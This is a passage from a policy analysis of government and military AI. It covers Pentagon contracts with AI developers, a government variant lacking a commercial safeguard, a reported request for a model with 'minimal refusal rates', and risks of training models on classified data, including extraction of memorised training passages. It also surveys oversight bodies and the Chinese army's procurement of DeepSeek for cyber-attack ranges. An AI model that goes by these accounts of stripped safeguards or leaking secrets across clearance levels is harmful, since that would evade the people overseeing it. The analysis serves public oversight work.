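These differences limit what readers can learn about a variant from the documents that developers publish. A company's system card reports its tests of a model and the risks it found, and its safety framework describes how it will manage the most serious ones. Both can cover the base model in detail without describing the variant. For example, Claude Gov lacks the safeguard in commercial Claude that can interrupt a harmful request, so someone who had read only about the commercial model could wrongly assume that Claude Gov had it too. Tests of the base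 model are still useful because the variant inherits most of its abilities, but they are a weaker guide to what the variant will refuse.

OpenAI has announced three limits on its Pentagon work, which it says are also in the signed agreement: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept obtained an amendment dated 27 February that would embed OpenAI engineers with military units, including combatant commands. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that legal experts doubt the three limits mean much without explicit exceptions in the contract. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called the deal "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo.

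There is also a dispute over what OpenAI agreed to build. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract amendment, which the government released to The Intercept, included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was labelled a draft. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February refers to OpenAI's agreement to an amendment with the same number. A government lawyer first confirmed that the released version was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a neutral party, but it published the documents. Whichever version OpenAI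 signed, the released text shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that refused less often than the public one.

Less is public about Google and xAI. The Intercept found no oversight section in their older documents, but it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, which might include one. A usage policy may matter least for open models from Nvidia or Reflection, because an agency that holds the parameters can retrain the model and the developer cannot withdraw it.

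The developer's legal duties cover its public model and, in part, any government copy that the developer fine-tunes. They mostly do not apply if the agency does the fine-tuning on its own machines. The law therefore requires the least for the version most likely to differ from the documented model.

### Contract terms in place of public rules

Contracts can cover work that national security exemptions remove from regulation. Anthropic's two bans applied inside classified systems, where no state regulator or European official could have imposed them, and its negotiators knew the model's weaknesses better than most legislators would. A company can also agree to terms in weeks, while Congress has spent years on AI legislation without settling the main questions.

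The main weakness of these contracts is enforcement. Only the company and the government are parties, so a person the military wrongly put under surveillance ordinarily could not sue under the contract. The company may never learn of a breach. Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. Engineers working beside the military may see more, but secrecy rules limit whom they can tell.

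A company that did discover a breach could go to court or stop supplying the model, but it could not take the quicker step of switching the system off, because NSPM-11 requires that no supplier be able to do so. Under the memorandum's termination provision, a firm that keeps insisting on limits could also lose all its work for the security agencies, not just the contract in dispute. The White House's plan to use the NSA agreement as a template suggested that companies might be able to keep some limits, since that agreement reportedly left out the "any lawful use" clause. Agency heads can grant waivers, so which approach prevails will depend on officials' choices.

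The other weakness is secrecy. The public learned the terms of the 2025 awards 14 months later, through a lawsuit, with large parts blacked out. Warren wrote to Hegseth about the matter in March 2026 and was still asking in July. Neither voters nor most legislators can tell whether a limit exists, how far it extends or whether the parties have amended it. A statute would at least have a public text, even if its application were secret.

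Contract terms also vary by supplier. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised the same concerns as Anthropic. Eight companies are on the classified networks, so if one model refuses an analyst's request, the analyst may be able to try another. A contract with a vendor also does not cover a model that an agency trains from scratch. The known terms limit what the Pentagon does with a finished model, but none requires it to tell an outside body how large its training runs are.

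### Who should decide what counts as acceptable use

Defenders of the "any lawful use" clause argue that it leaves decisions with officials who answer to voters. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute accepted that a company may decline the government's business, but objected to a supplier of critical systems keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do. After the September ruling, Michael wrote more bluntly that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

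The companies' own record supports part of this argument. About two years ago, OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses. Google also reversed its ban on weapons and some kinds of surveillance. A limit that a board can drop when the market changes is a poor basis for national policy. A future supplier's unelected managers might also refuse a use that most citizens support, such as defending the country against a missile attack.

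Anthropic set the terms on which it would sell, but did not claim a right to decide what the military may do. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier, and Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could go elsewhere. The two sides largely agreed on that point, but disputed in court whether the government could also penalise the company for refusing.

The argument that elected government should decide is also stronger when Congress has made a choice. Warren notes that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main rule is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government can legally buy commercial data on Americans mostly because Congress has not acted. In both areas, a contract that allows "any lawful use" leaves the decision to executive officials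 who interpret the law largely in private. A limit in the contract is then one of the few outside checks.

A statute would address both sides' concerns better than the clause or a vendor's policy, because Congress could forbid a use or permit it openly, and every supplier and agency would face the same rule. A narrower bill before the Senate covers incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. It would give officials information about failures that they now get only if a contract provides for it, but a model built entirely inside an agency would have no supplier to report its failures.

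## Plans to train models on classified data, and who in government would see them

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing an American defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. Models on classified networks could already process secret files but had not been trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes the report as the first known sign that makers of large language models might train on such material. Earlier contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

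Under the plan, the Pentagon would place a copy of a commercial model in a data centre accredited for classified work and train it there on the department's files. Officials first want to see how well models learn from unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. The department would still own the data, and company staff with clearances would see them only in rare cases.

Owning the data does not settle who owns the model trained on it. If the company owned the trained copy, it would hold a product made partly from state secrets that it could never remove from the secure facility. If the Pentagon owned it, the Pentagon could keep training it without the company, and most of the developer's legal duties would no longer apply.

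An article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence, recommends the conventional order of training, in which a model first learns the format and vocabulary of military documents from unclassified text and then trains on classified libraries inside an air-gapped system. Controlling who can extract classified information from the trained model is harder.

### Reading secret files and learning from them

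Commercial models usually work with secret files through retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages for the model without changing its parameters. The software can check permissions on every search, so an analyst who studies Iranian shipping doesn't receive reports from a source in Moscow. Brian Raymond, who runs the data company Unstructured, makes this case for retrieval in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*

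Training on a passage slightly changes a model's parameters and leaves no separate copy that could be locked or deleted. The model can still reproduce the passage. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-2 and recovered more than 600 passages it had memorised, including names and contact details. Some of these passages appeared in only one training document.

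A model could therefore leak information between clearance levels. To see classified information, American officials need both a clearance, such as Secret or Top Secret, and a specific need to know. The Pentagon's classified networks are also divided by level. Breaking Defense (2026) describes Impact Level 6 as the tier for secret data and Impact Level 7 as a semi-official term for the tier above. If the Pentagon trained a model on Top Secret reports and then offered it at Impact Level 6, a user with the lower clearance might obtain a detail from those reports by asking an ordinary question. The user and the model's operators might not realise where it came from.

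The safe approach is to classify a model at the level of the most secret material in its training data, but that shuts out most of the people who would benefit from it. The Pentagon could instead train a separate copy for each group of users, which would take more computing and leave more copies to protect. Emily Harding of CSIS told The News International that agencies face a catch-22, in which too much data creates security risks and too little makes the tools less effective.

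Section 4(f) of NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 security memorandum, increases the pressure on security agencies to share AI data and models. It gives them 120 days, until 3 October, to start joint exchanges that work across several "enclaves", meaning separately protected networks. An agency that receives a model trained on thousands of documents can't read a classification marking, as it could on a single document, and has to trust the sender's account of what went into the model.

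Agencies still have reasons to want models trained on classified data. A model trained on years of sonar recordings might recognise a submarine that no text search would find, and one trained on an agency's jargon will misread fewer reports.

### Why a compute threshold would miss it

By a standard estimate, training a language model takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token, or word fragment, it processes. Suppose the Pentagon takes a model with a trillion parameters and trains it three times over on 10 billion tokens of intelligence reports, or about 15 million pages. That would take 6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^10 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a fiftieth of the AI Act's threshold and less than a five-hundredth of the 10^26 in Order 14110 and the state laws. The real figure could be lower still, because many large models use only some of their parameters for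 each token.

To reach 10^26 with this model, the Pentagon would need to train it on some 8 billion pages, three times each. Satellite images, video and intercepted signals could supply far more data than reports do. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, can also use a great deal of computation. Even so, the project MIT Technology Review described would most likely stay below every threshold now in law, although it could put more secrets into a model than a much larger run on public text. A rule meant to cover it would have to depend on the kind of data used as well as the amount of computation.

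### What has happened since March

The Pentagon does not seem to have announced that training on classified data has begun. The best evidence that it wants more than a standard product comes from the contracts The Intercept obtained. According to Biddle, the disputed OpenAI document lists testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets" among the company's deliverables. OpenAI's February agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text. "Refinement" might mean training on classified data, or only adjusting what the model refuses.

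Vincent described the models that joined GenAI.mil in August as government-tuned, but that platform handles only unclassified work. One official told her in an interview that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) or connect the model to an inbox.

Officials may also be able to bypass the companies. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* advertises open models, delivered to American agencies through Palantir, that governments can modify and fine-tune. This is marketing material, so it shows that the option exists but not whether any agency has used it.

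### Computers that the government owns

When the government trains models on its own machines, no cloud company can observe the training. The Energy Department has long run such machines, and the Pentagon wants many more.

| Project | Stage | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore laboratory | Running | Supercomputer for classified nuclear weapons work |
| Venado, Los Alamos laboratory | Running | Supercomputer on which OpenAI installed one of its models in 2025 |
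| Genesis Mission | Ordered and partly funded | Energy Department platform for scientific AI |
| Solstice, Argonne laboratory | Announced October 2025 | Planned machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips |
| AI Arsenal | Requested from Congress | $29.5 billion plan for military AI computing |
| Secure facilities under NSPM-11 | Roadmap ordered | New high-security AI data centres |
| Data centres on nine Army bases | Proposals invited | Commercial buildings on leased land |

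President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools in one platform and to use federal data to train scientific models. It gave the department 270 days, until late August 2026, to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in spending, as well as agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Section 4(d) of NSPM-11 adds that the energy secretary should use the mission to apply AI to national security. Neither document orders the department to train a general-purpose model to rival the commercial ones.

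The laboratories have enough computing power to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. El Capitan has about 44,500 AMD chips, which can perform some 4.4 × 10^19 operations a second at a precision suited to training, so the run would take 26 days at full speed and nearly 80 at a third of that speed. The machine would have fallen below the cluster threshold in Order 14110. But the laboratory would have to suspend much of its nuclear weapons work for months, and its managers and the weapons designers who share the machine would almost certainly notice. Solstice, which has newer chips, could finish in about two weeks at a third of its top speed, though Argonne plans to share it with scientists and companies.

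The Pentagon's request is larger than any of this. DefenseScoop reported in May that the department wanted $29.5 billion in the 2027 financial year for its AI Arsenal, which an official called "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure". At Amazon's cost per gigawatt, that would pay for roughly 770 megawatts, or about 380,000 modern chips. Running at a third of their top speed, those chips could in theory complete 10^26 operations in under four days. The real number of chips would be smaller, because the money is also meant to modernise existing infrastructure and the department wants machines in several places.

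Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes another request, for "sovereign" computing that the government owns and controls outright. The $4.2 billion may be part of the AI Arsenal, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

Neither request is an appropriation. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the total 2027 defence request at $1.45 trillion, of which $350 billion is mandatory funding. The mandatory part depends on budget reconciliation, as Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* explains. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a spending bill by simple majority, so the request would be hard to pass if Democrats control Congress from January 2027. It is unclear how much of the AI Arsenal depends on reconciliation.

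Section 4(b) of NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days to write a roadmap for the security agencies' computing needs, including new high-security facilities and a range for testing AI, all "subject to the availability of appropriations". Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, reports that the Army wants developers to lease land at nine bases and build commercial data centres that supply their own power, so the state would not own the computing.

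No US government body is publicly known to have pre-trained a model at 10^26 FLOP. Pre-training is the main run that builds a model from scratch. The best-documented efforts by public institutions elsewhere are much smaller. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research body, trained Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the same estimate as before, that took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. In 2025 Swiss public universities trained their 70-billion-parameter Apertus model on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both teams published their models. A classified programme would leave no such record, but the May 2026 shortage of chips on classified clouds and the Pentagon's dependence on commercial suppliers suggest that no American agency had a comparable model of its own.

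### The agency and its budget

If a Pentagon intelligence agency used 2 × 10^26 FLOP on government-owned machines to pre-train a model on intercepted messages, no regulator outside the executive branch would have a right to a report, but the agency would not be acting entirely alone.

The agency's director can demand full information about the training run, and the defence secretary can demand it from the director. Department lawyers would review how the agency uses intercepted data. All of them depend on what the programme's managers tell them, which is why Congress created a separate testing office in the Pentagon in 1983 and required its director to report to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth cut that office from 94 staff to 46. He argued that it duplicated other work, but a classified model would now have fewer testers who do not answer to the people building it.

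If a company took part, its staff would provide additional scrutiny, though their employer would want to keep its contract. OpenAI says its Pentagon agreement keeps cleared employees "in the loop" and limits deployment to the cloud, where its safety software continues to run.

Budget officials at the Pentagon and the White House see classified spending plans and would certainly see the purchase of a large cluster, but they might not see a training run on it. On the cluster that $9 billion might buy for the spy agencies, the electricity for a twelve-day run of 10^26 operations would cost a little over $5 million at $80 a megawatt-hour. Renting the same 115,000 chips for that time at $2 an hour each would cost about $66 million and produce an invoice. State ownership therefore makes the hardware more visible in the budget than renting would, but leaves much less trace there of each later training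 run.

### Inspectors general

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside each department with wide access to its records and staff. They can investigate classified programmes, and they report their findings to Congress as well as to the department's head. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing certain sensitive matters, including intelligence, but the inspector general must then tell Congress.

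Inspectors general have had some success in overseeing secret programmes. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched computers used by Senate investigators, after the CIA's director had publicly dismissed the accusation. Inspectors general lack job security, however. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once, including those for the Pentagon and the Energy Department, the two departments most likely to train a large government model. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, which requires 30 days' notice to Congress and a detailed reason, but she did not reinstate them.

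A president can lawfully remove an inspector general by following that procedure, and an official deciding whether to open an inquiry into one of the administration's favoured AI projects presumably knows this.

### Congress

The president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not yet begun. Separately, the Pentagon must report annually to the armed services and appropriations committees on special access programmes, which restrict information more tightly than ordinary Top Secret projects do. It must also notify these committees 30 days before starting such a programme. For the most sensitive programmes, it can tell only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

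The law has no category for a training run, so the intelligence committees' claim to know about one depends on how the agency labels it. If the agency describes the work as training a model to find terrorists in intercepted messages, the committees have a strong claim. If it calls the same work computer research or an upgrade to office software, their claim is weaker, and they would have to learn enough to ask about it.

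Congress has sometimes learned of secret programmes late. The CIA began detaining and interrogating terrorism suspects in 2002, but withheld the details from most members of the Senate intelligence committee until President Bush acknowledged the programme in September 2006. Those members therefore could not question it, and the few who knew could not consult their colleagues or most of their own staff.

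Contact with the Pentagon has become harder since January 2025. In October 2025 Hegseth ordered that the department's communications with Congress go through its central legislative affairs office. This can prevent contradictory answers, but it also means a programme manager must ask permission before telling committee staff about a worrying test result. Senator Warren's long effort to obtain the text of the classified-network agreements concerned contracts the Pentagon had announced. Senators would have less to ask about if the Pentagon never announced a training run.

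### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress, and some of its staff hold high clearances. It can examine most Pentagon programmes but has much less power over intelligence, because the law bars it from suing for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence.

The office can examine a training run only if the agency has recorded it somewhere the office can look, and the Pentagon's records have had gaps. In 2022 the office criticised the department's inventory of AI projects for, among other things, leaving out classified ones. The Intercept's lawsuit suggests that record-keeping is still a problem even for known contracts. Biddle reports that the government's lawyer promised to share the correct version of the disputed OpenAI document but could not say when.

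### Courts

Courts see a secret programme only when somebody brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to surveillance because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their own messages. Someone whose messages had been used to train a classified model would face the same difficulty. Even a plaintiff with proof could lose if the government showed that the trial would expose state secrets.

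The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, is a partial exception. It reviews the rules that agencies follow when they handle certain intercepted communications, so it could ask whether those rules allow training, but it relies on the government to describe the government's own systems accurately. In 2009 the court learned that for more than two years the NSA had been checking phone records against a watch list on which most numbers did not meet the required legal standard. The agency said that no one there had a complete technical understanding of the system. The judge tightened the rules, but only after the government reported its own mistake.

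Freedom of information lawsuits can uncover contracts, as The Intercept showed. They are much less useful for learning about a model built entirely inside an agency, because no contract describes it and classified records are exempt from release.

### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, has made the most developed argument that these checks will not be enough. *The Double Black Box* (2025) describes national security agencies' secret use of AI as one black box inside another. Secrecy keeps the public from seeing the agencies' work, and even the makers of modern AI often cannot explain why it produced a particular result.

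Deeks's argument depends on how secrecy and opaque algorithms interact. When a civilian agency uses an opaque algorithm, outsiders can test it, journalists can collect its mistakes, and people it has harmed can sue, but secrecy removes those checks. In an ordinary secret programme, cleared overseers can still question the officials who made each decision about their evidence and reasons. This is less useful when the officials relied on an opaque model, because they may not know the reasons either. Deeks worries that Congress, the courts and even senior officials will then be unable to tell whether the government is acting lawfully and competently.

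One reply is that cleared overseers already deal with secrets just as technical. Few legislators understand how a nuclear warhead works or how the NSA breaks a cipher, but Congress funds both and has sometimes forced changes. It relies on expert staff, laboratory directors who must certify the weapons each year, and the independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which inspects nuclear weapons sites and makes recommendations to the energy secretary. On this view, AI needs the same kind of arrangement, with more engineers on the committees' staff.

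The comparison holds up in part. Warhead designers work from well-understood physics and decades of explosive tests, and can say fairly precisely what would count as a failure. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a language model will deceive an analyst or repeat a source's name to the wrong reader. The 2009 phone-records case also supports Deeks's argument, since the NSA could not accurately explain even a conventional database to a judge with full access.

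Her argument is stronger against using a model than against training one, though. An overseer doesn't need to understand a model's reasoning to ask how many operations the training run took, what data the agency used, who tested the result and which networks received it. A competent agency should have these ordinary facts on file. The main obstacle to learning them is secrecy, which cleared overseers exist to get past.

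### Proposals for cleared oversight

Deeks's 2023 Lawfare article, *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposed a statute for the riskiest national security uses of AI, modeled on the law for covert operations. Under that law, the president must personally approve covert operations in writing and notify Congress, usually before they begin. Under her proposal, a senior official would have to approve the AI uses, and congressional committees would be notified. An identifiable official would then be responsible for each decision, even though it stayed secret. To extend the statute to training, Congress would have to define which runs are risky, and the fine-tuning example shows that computation alone would be a poor test. The statute could instead have two triggers, such as any run above 10^26 FLOP and any general-purpose model trained on particular kinds of data, including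 intercepted messages or reports from human sources.

Congress could also ask for a regular classified report on model training. It already requires an annual one, through 2029, on the Pentagon's approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The training report could take one page per model. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on highly advanced AI and report back by January 2027. That could be a first chance to ask about in-house training. The main objection is that a complete list of classified models would be valuable to foreign spies. The Pentagon's annual reports on special access programmes carry the same risk, and Congress has required them for decades.

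Using evaluators with security clearances is the least speculative idea, because the government has already had them test companies' models. In 2024, specialists from the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration tested Anthropic's Claude in a Top Secret setting to see whether it could reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. They could also test a Pentagon model, but they would be less suitable for testing a Genesis Mission model because their own department runs the mission. The Commerce Department's civilian testing centre would be more independent, but it would need more cleared staff and a legal right to enter.

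Patel and Toomey's preferred model for a new oversight body is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it with too few members to act as a body. A new oversight body would be equally vulnerable to dismissals unless Congress protected its members and the courts upheld that protection.

Congress can limit an activity without creating a new oversight body by refusing to fund it. In 2003 it ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. The public ban had a classified annex, and journalists later reported that parts of the research had continued at the NSA under other names. Voters who had objected to the programme could not have known this, though members of Congress who had read the annex could have.

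## China: state and military AI computing under military-civil fusion

China regulates generative AI closely, but its rules cover what companies offer the public. A model that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) trains for its own staff does not have to be registered with civilian regulators, even though the rules contain no national security exemption like the EU's. The comparison with Europe and the United States is limited because the Communist Party controls both the army and the civilian regulators.

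### Registration of public AI services

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other central regulators on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to people in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

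A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. This requirement is the nearest Chinese equivalent of the AI Act's duty to notify the Commission, but it depends on what the service could do rather than how much computation was used in training.

A PLA research institute that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP for its own analysts would have nothing to file, and neither would a company that trained the same model under an army contract. If the company later put the model into a public app, it would have to register the app, and the regulator would learn of a model that the army might already have used for a year. Article 2 makes no exception for public bodies, so its text appears to require the PLA to make the same filing as a company if it offered a chatbot to potential recruits.

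The regulator's draft of April 2023 was broader, covering anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public, directly or indirectly, according to PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The final text dropped "develops" and kept only direct providers. Reuters' *China publishes interim rules on generative AI* connects the change to Beijing's wish to help the technology industry during a weak economic recovery. The draft would not have covered the army either, since it also applied only to services for the public. The army's freedom from registration looks like a by-product of rules that treat AI mainly as a source of public content.

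### Military networks and military data

Two broader laws do mention the military. Under Article 79 of the Cybersecurity Law, the Central Military Commission "shall separately regulate the security protection of military networks", according to the English text in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the armed forces.

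Article 54 of the Data Security Law contains a matching provision for military data, but translators disagree about it. In DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, the commission writes its measures "according to provisions separate from this Law". In the Chinese original, the commission writes them separately but on the basis of the law, which the Cyber Policy Portal translates as "in accordance with this Law". On DigiChina's wording, the army's data rules would be independent of the statute. On the better reading, which follows the Chinese, the commission has to start from the statute's requirements, such as grading data by importance and monitoring for leaks. But it still writes and enforces the rules, so no civilian regulator could ask which intercepted messages a unit had used to train a model.

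Both laws have separate provisions for state secrets. A network that holds them must follow the secrecy laws as well as the Cybersecurity Law, so a civilian contractor that trains a secret model on its own servers stays under the Cybersecurity Law. An army institute on a military network answers to the commission instead. The contractor's duties are mostly to prevent hacking and leaks, and it doesn't have to tell anyone how large its training runs are.

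Unlike the EU's exclusion, the Chinese statutes name the body that must do the regulating, the Central Military Commission. The commission is not known to have published any rules on training AI models, though it may have secret ones.

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, with a new article on AI. The article directs the state, in general terms, to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. It does not require developers to register training runs. The amended law keeps the provision on military networks, and no other 2026 measure appears to have brought the army's models under civilian registration.

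### How fusion works

Military-civil fusion is the policy of sharing technology, firms, universities and infrastructure between civilian and military use. It grew out of an older policy, which from 1978 under Deng Xiaoping mainly encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the current term to Hu Jintao in 2007. Xi Jinping has since made it central to defence policy. Officials have used the term less often in public in recent years, for unclear reasons, but their goals seem unchanged.

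In 2017 the party set up a commission under Xi to direct the policy. Many of the organisations that carry it out are older. State-owned conglomerates build the weapons. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities that do research for the army. The civilian cabinet also has a role, because the China Justice Observer's *Law of China on National Defense* puts it in charge of economic mobilisation, which in wartime could presumably include data centres.

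The Chinese military both provides computing to civilian institutions and seeks it from outside suppliers. The National University of Defense Technology, part of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), designed Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2015, and a civilian centre in Guangzhou ran it. In July 2024 a PLA unit sought an outside supplier for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour). The supplier also had to be able to provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips.

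Models reach the military more easily, because most Chinese developers publish theirs. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A Chinese army unit can download Qwen or DeepSeek without signing a contract or telling the developer. Any foreign army can do the same, so this channel depends little on military-civil fusion policy.

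Less is public about the movement of people. One clue is the ownership of iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition firm that sells to the PLA. Its parent, iFlytek, sold its shares in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the ultimate owners afterwards. Staff and know-how could easily move between companies linked in this way without any record.

American agencies also rely on commercial models, but the two countries differ more clearly in what happens when a supplier objects. No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly resisted the PLA as Anthropic resisted the Pentagon. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies, and the Data Security Law obliges organisations to cooperate when those agencies lawfully demand data. Neither provision names the PLA, but a company that has to help the security services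 has little reason to expect it could refuse the military.

Most suppliers probably need no pressure to take army work, and at this level fusion looks much like ordinary government contracting. The attractions McFaul and colleagues list include subsidies, prestige, better margins than in the crowded civilian market, and a chance at later invitation-only contracts. They counted 3,789 organisations bidding on AI-related army contracts over two years.

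### What the procurement records contain

The PLA publishes many of its tenders and contract awards online, and most of what outsiders know about its AI comes from people who have collected them. McFaul and colleagues at CSET studied the awards. Costello (2026) searched the records for restricted American chips in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, written for WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by the research group C4ADS, covers university purchases.

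| | McFaul and colleagues | Costello | C4ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 2,857 notices of AI-related awards by the PLA | More than 3,800 military and government procurement records | Contracts of Chinese universities and research institutions |
| Period | January 2023 to December 2024 | 2019 to 2025 | July 2025 to mid-January 2026 |
| Main count | 1,560 winners | 374 companies in the supply network | At least 56 restricted chips |
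| Money | $535.5 million, from the 2,090 notices that give a value | Not stated | $1.7 million |

McFaul and colleagues used keyword searches and language models to find the AI-related notices, and checked a sample by hand. Their definition covers drones, virtual reality, logistics software and data processing as well as language models, so the total is far more than the PLA spent on anything like a training run. But it understates military AI spending overall, because classified purchases don't appear and a quarter of the notices give no price.

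State-owned conglomerates and institutions with long-standing military ties remain the leading contractors. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned enterprise, and the Seven Sons universities won 114 between them. A newer finding is that many smaller firms also take part. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, McFaul and colleagues found that 243 were companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned. Those companies won 764 contracts, more than the conglomerates or the research institutions did. The researchers acknowledge that some of these companies must have state ties that their websites omit.

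Their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned enterprises. Notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20%, although the study reports 16%.

The contract prices give a rough idea of whether these awards could have paid for training a large model. At the rental price used earlier for American chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $66 million. The average award with a published value was about $256,000, which would rent enough computing for about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the AI Act's threshold. One of the larger contracts in the study, $5.1 million for a big-data system at an electronics institute in Nanjing, would pay for less than 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and it was not for training a model. All the awards together would pay for about eight runs of 10^26 FLOP, but the PLA spread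 that money over more than two thousand contracts for other things, so if it has paid for a very large run, it did so outside these notices.

### Which models the army uses

In 2025 the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was most interested in DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose open models had become famous that January. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek's models and only one mentioned Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published the same month, found dozens of procurement documents in six months for tools built on DeepSeek. The counts differ probably because the two sources searched differently.

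McFaul and Bresnick describe some of the notices in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August 2025 a unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, question answering, drafting documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images. Other notices were for using DeepSeek to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a training ground for hackers, that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

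The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on 20 November that adds more recent cases. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the procurement evidence. One notice, for a cyber range, contains the same two phrases as the Anhui notice, so both may belong to a single project. In October 2024 another buyer sought the GLM models of Zhipu, a leading Beijing developer, for a military office network where staff could adapt them. In January 2026 the army sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system.

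All of these documents describe what units wanted to buy. Tenders can fail, and units may not use the systems they install. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek. The records are better evidence that Chinese officers see commercial models as the obvious starting point than that the models work well for the military.

There is also some direct evidence that the army trains models itself. According to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found military researchers practising distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber unit in Beijing, wanted help with sensitive military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had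 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. It isn't clear how they kept sensitive code away from GPT-3.5 in the process.

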